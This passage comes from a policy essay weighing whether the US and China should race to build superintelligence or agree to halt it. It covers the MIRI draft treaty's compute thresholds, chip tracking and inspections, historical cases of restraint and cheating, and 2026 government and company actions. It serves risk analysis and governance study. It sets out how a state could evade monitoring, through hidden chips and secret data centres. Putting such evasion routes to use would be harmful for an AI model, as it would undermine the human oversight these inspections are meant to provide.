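At 10 per cent, a country with these values should race whatever its rival does. At 95 per cent, it should hold back even if it is 90 per cent sure that its rival will race, because it would gain almost nothing by racing if the rival raced too, and would lose almost everything by racing if the rival held back. At 100 per cent, winning is no better than losing, so a selfish government has as much reason to stop as a generous one.

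The last row also shows why advocates of a halt want an agreement. A country that stops alone loses nothing, but if its rival goes ahead, stopping gains it at most some time.

This argument works only if *d* is very high no matter who builds the AI, and most insiders reject that. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei describes people who imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks developers can change the odds and, with the right choices, make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, but experts don't usually consider doom nearly certain either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, from AI that can outperform people at every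 task.

Scher and colleagues try not to rely on extinction being nearly certain. They say even a 10 per cent chance is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times smaller. But that is a claim about how much danger a government may impose on people, not about whether winning has value. A president who accepted the 10 per cent figure and feared China could still want to race.

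The result depends on how bad the president thinks extinction is, and the table treats it as only as bad as winning is good. By the earlier formula, someone who thinks extinction is far worse than that can prefer mutual restraint even at a 10 per cent risk. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization. Halt advocates can therefore argue that both countries should want to stop without persuading anyone of Yudkowsky's view of alignment, but they need that view to argue that a country should stop trying to win when it expects its rival to cheat.

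### What halt advocates ask for

People often reject a halt by arguing that China would not stop if America did. In Scott Alexander's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause keeps proposing a bilateral agreement, and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be madness. The supporter has real doubts about such an agreement, including that China might refuse or cheat, but never gets to discuss them.

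The dialogue quotes the main advocates. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause enforced by a treaty that includes China. Yudkowsky's book states that "the goal is not to have your country unilaterally cease AI research". He wants enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that no country would be disadvantaged by agreeing. David Krueger, who spoke at protests for a pause, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then everyone else.

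An actor that offers a conditional pause promises to stop if the others do, so it gives up little until they accept. It might still doubt that the others would keep their word, so the details of enforcement matter a great deal.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed answer to the complaint that advocates of a halt have no plan. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council, which could later admit other powers. A technical body would run inspections. The coalition would aim to include every country, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

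The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the upper limit, and today's most advanced models exceed it a thousandfold if they use about 10²⁷ operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

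Governments could enforce the limits by controlling advanced chips. They would find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work and informers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips and check whether they were running old models or training new ones.

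If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit. To finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in six months, a cheat would need about 63,000. A government might hide 16 chips in an office, but 63,000 would need a large data centre and a lot of electricity.

The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, probably its most unwelcome part. Scher and colleagues call such bans "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think this one is necessary because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² after a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and anyone could train it without being monitored. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. That may be feasible because only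 thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Countries outside the coalition would face export controls and sanctions. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could go as far as disrupting the project. The halt would last until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked, which could take decades.

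Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could leak secrets. The United States would give up its lead. Governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, although they argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a worse threat to freedom. The halt might also fail. Leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence first and abandoning the agreement so they can build it themselves.

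Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. That may be less true a year later. They wanted to stop before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. By late 2026, AI was already substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. A halt that began now would probably need those more intrusive controls on the use of existing models.

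### Human cloning and Soviet anthrax

Grace argues that countries hold back valuable technologies quite often, though some insiders treat restraint on this scale as unheard of. Her best example is human reproduction. A country might gain from cloning people or editing their genes, yet hardly anyone pursues either, and governments arrived at this restraint largely without negotiating with one another. When a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies, China sent him to prison.

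That case disproves the idea that somebody will always build whatever is possible and useful. It also shows that Beijing can punish its own scientists for work that might have given China an advantage. But restraint is easier with cloning than with AI. A cloned child would take twenty years to become useful, most people find the idea repellent, and militaries don't fear a rival's clones. AI already makes money and finds flaws in enemy software. Grace's example would be a closer comparison if leaders came to find superintelligence as repellent as cloning.

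The Biological Weapons Convention shows how restraint can fail between rival powers. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

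Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. In an assurance game, suspicion alone can break an agreement, and the convention did little to reduce it because it gave nobody the right to inspect a member's laboratories. The MIRI draft does provide for inspections. Frontier AI training is also harder to hide than a fermenter in a vaccine factory.

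That advantage shrinks if algorithms keep improving. AI that needed 63,000 chips would be easy to police, but policing AI that needed 50 would be much more like policing anthrax. The Soviet case is therefore a good reason to insist on inspections and start them early. It is weaker evidence that inspections would fail, since the convention didn't include any.

### The no-halt premise in 2026

The events of 2026 tested whether companies and governments were willing to halt more than whether a halt was technically possible. The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web published *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed. The signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

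Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." If he meant one company, the continuation premise is a sufficient reply, because its American rivals are only months behind. If he meant all of them, it is a weak reply, because people who ran rival laboratories had signed the same letter and could have offered to stop together. Even then, "just" somewhat understates the difficulty, since Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

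The letter conceded that no company or country would slow down unilaterally. This was too pessimistic about companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training within weeks. But their restraint gained very little time. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that Anthropic's later six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. They think this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept waiting 14 days before using new models for research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

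The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" China probably wouldn't wait if nobody had asked it to, so his question is a good objection to a long American slowdown with no deal. Halt advocates would say that China might wait if it had signed an agreement and could inspect American data centres, or if its leaders feared losing control themselves. Other critics suspected the companies of trying to shut out smaller competitors. That suspicion applies less to a halt, which would stop the leading companies first.

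Governments did less than the companies. The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump said that winning the AI race would help deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). His claim applies the difference premise to a country. A few days later, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that the United States and China each saw the other as the problem.

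Trump and Xi met in Washington that month and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to disclose. There is no sign that Washington proposed any limit on training. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and said of cooperation with China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

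Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position. Trump's was the clearest refusal of a halt in the autumn of 2026, though Xi had not offered one either, and his government had dismissed the American executives' warnings as fearmongering. An insider who says China would never agree to a halt is predicting its answer to an offer that Washington has not made.

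On 29 September, Trump got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no new legal requirements, though it acknowledged that laws might eventually make sense.

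Two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He also thinks that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. The accord did little to change those incentives. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. The accord does show that fierce rivals can sign the same document within weeks of a scare, but it let them all carry on, so it is weak evidence of whether they would sign a halt.

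Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In two months the presidents had moved, at least in what they said, from a hotline to a shared principle, but neither had accepted a limit on what his country could build.

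The no-halt premise fairly describes 2026, but that doesn't prove a halt is impossible. American policy could change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. But Trump would still be president, and any deal with Xi would need him.

Amodei's estimate of 6 December, that the chances of China joining a pause are "very low" but "we should try", is a reasonable reading of this record. How much trying is worth depends partly on how much a pause would help. If there were a 3 per cent chance of getting a pause, and a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, trying would be worth 0.3 points on average. That is a tenth of what the careful company contributed by staying in the race in the earlier example, where the race was exogenous.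 If a serious American offer raised the chance to 30 per cent, trying would be worth as much as staying. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a low estimate doesn't justify a small effort, since the chance of an agreement depends partly on how hard people with Amodei's influence push for one.

### While there is no agreement

Amodei and the halt advocates are closer than they were in January. They agree that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, that an indefinite American pause that China didn't match would be a mistake, and that a verifiable global pause would be worth having. They also share some next steps. The MIRI draft would be phased in, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries, and Amodei's evaluators and the incident channel would fit quite well there.

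Both camps also want chip controls, but for different purposes. In the draft, the controls apply to countries that refuse to join, and China helps to run them. In Amodei's plan, they apply to China, which would make it harder to recruit China to help with enforcement.

They disagree most about how long the work will take. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might help substantially but want to be ready for decades. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, waiting decades would do great harm. Specialized AI could still deliver some of those cures during a halt, though perhaps more slowly.

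The choice is most urgent for people who have to act before any agreement exists. Amodei would keep training models, but more slowly, while democracies hold China back and negotiate. Grace suggests steps that need no treaty, such as moving money and researchers to safer work or not publishing results that would speed up rivals. She thinks people worried about AI tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. She also finds it odd that they will try to align a superintelligence but consider it too ambitious to persuade governments to wait.

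Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before there is a deal, partly to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". The unilateral pause would be temporary, and the size of the American lead would limit how long it could safely last.

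An insider can object that a pause would waste part of the lead if China used the talks to catch up. Waiting is risky too, because chips spread, algorithms improve, and governments may build secret data centres that inspectors would later struggle to find. If the talks failed, Lifland's advice would look much like Amodei's present plan, so the two differ mainly over whether to try a pause first. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the fallback too, because if superintelligence kills whoever builds it, resuming would gain nothing, even at a pace meant to be both cautious and fast enough to beat China.
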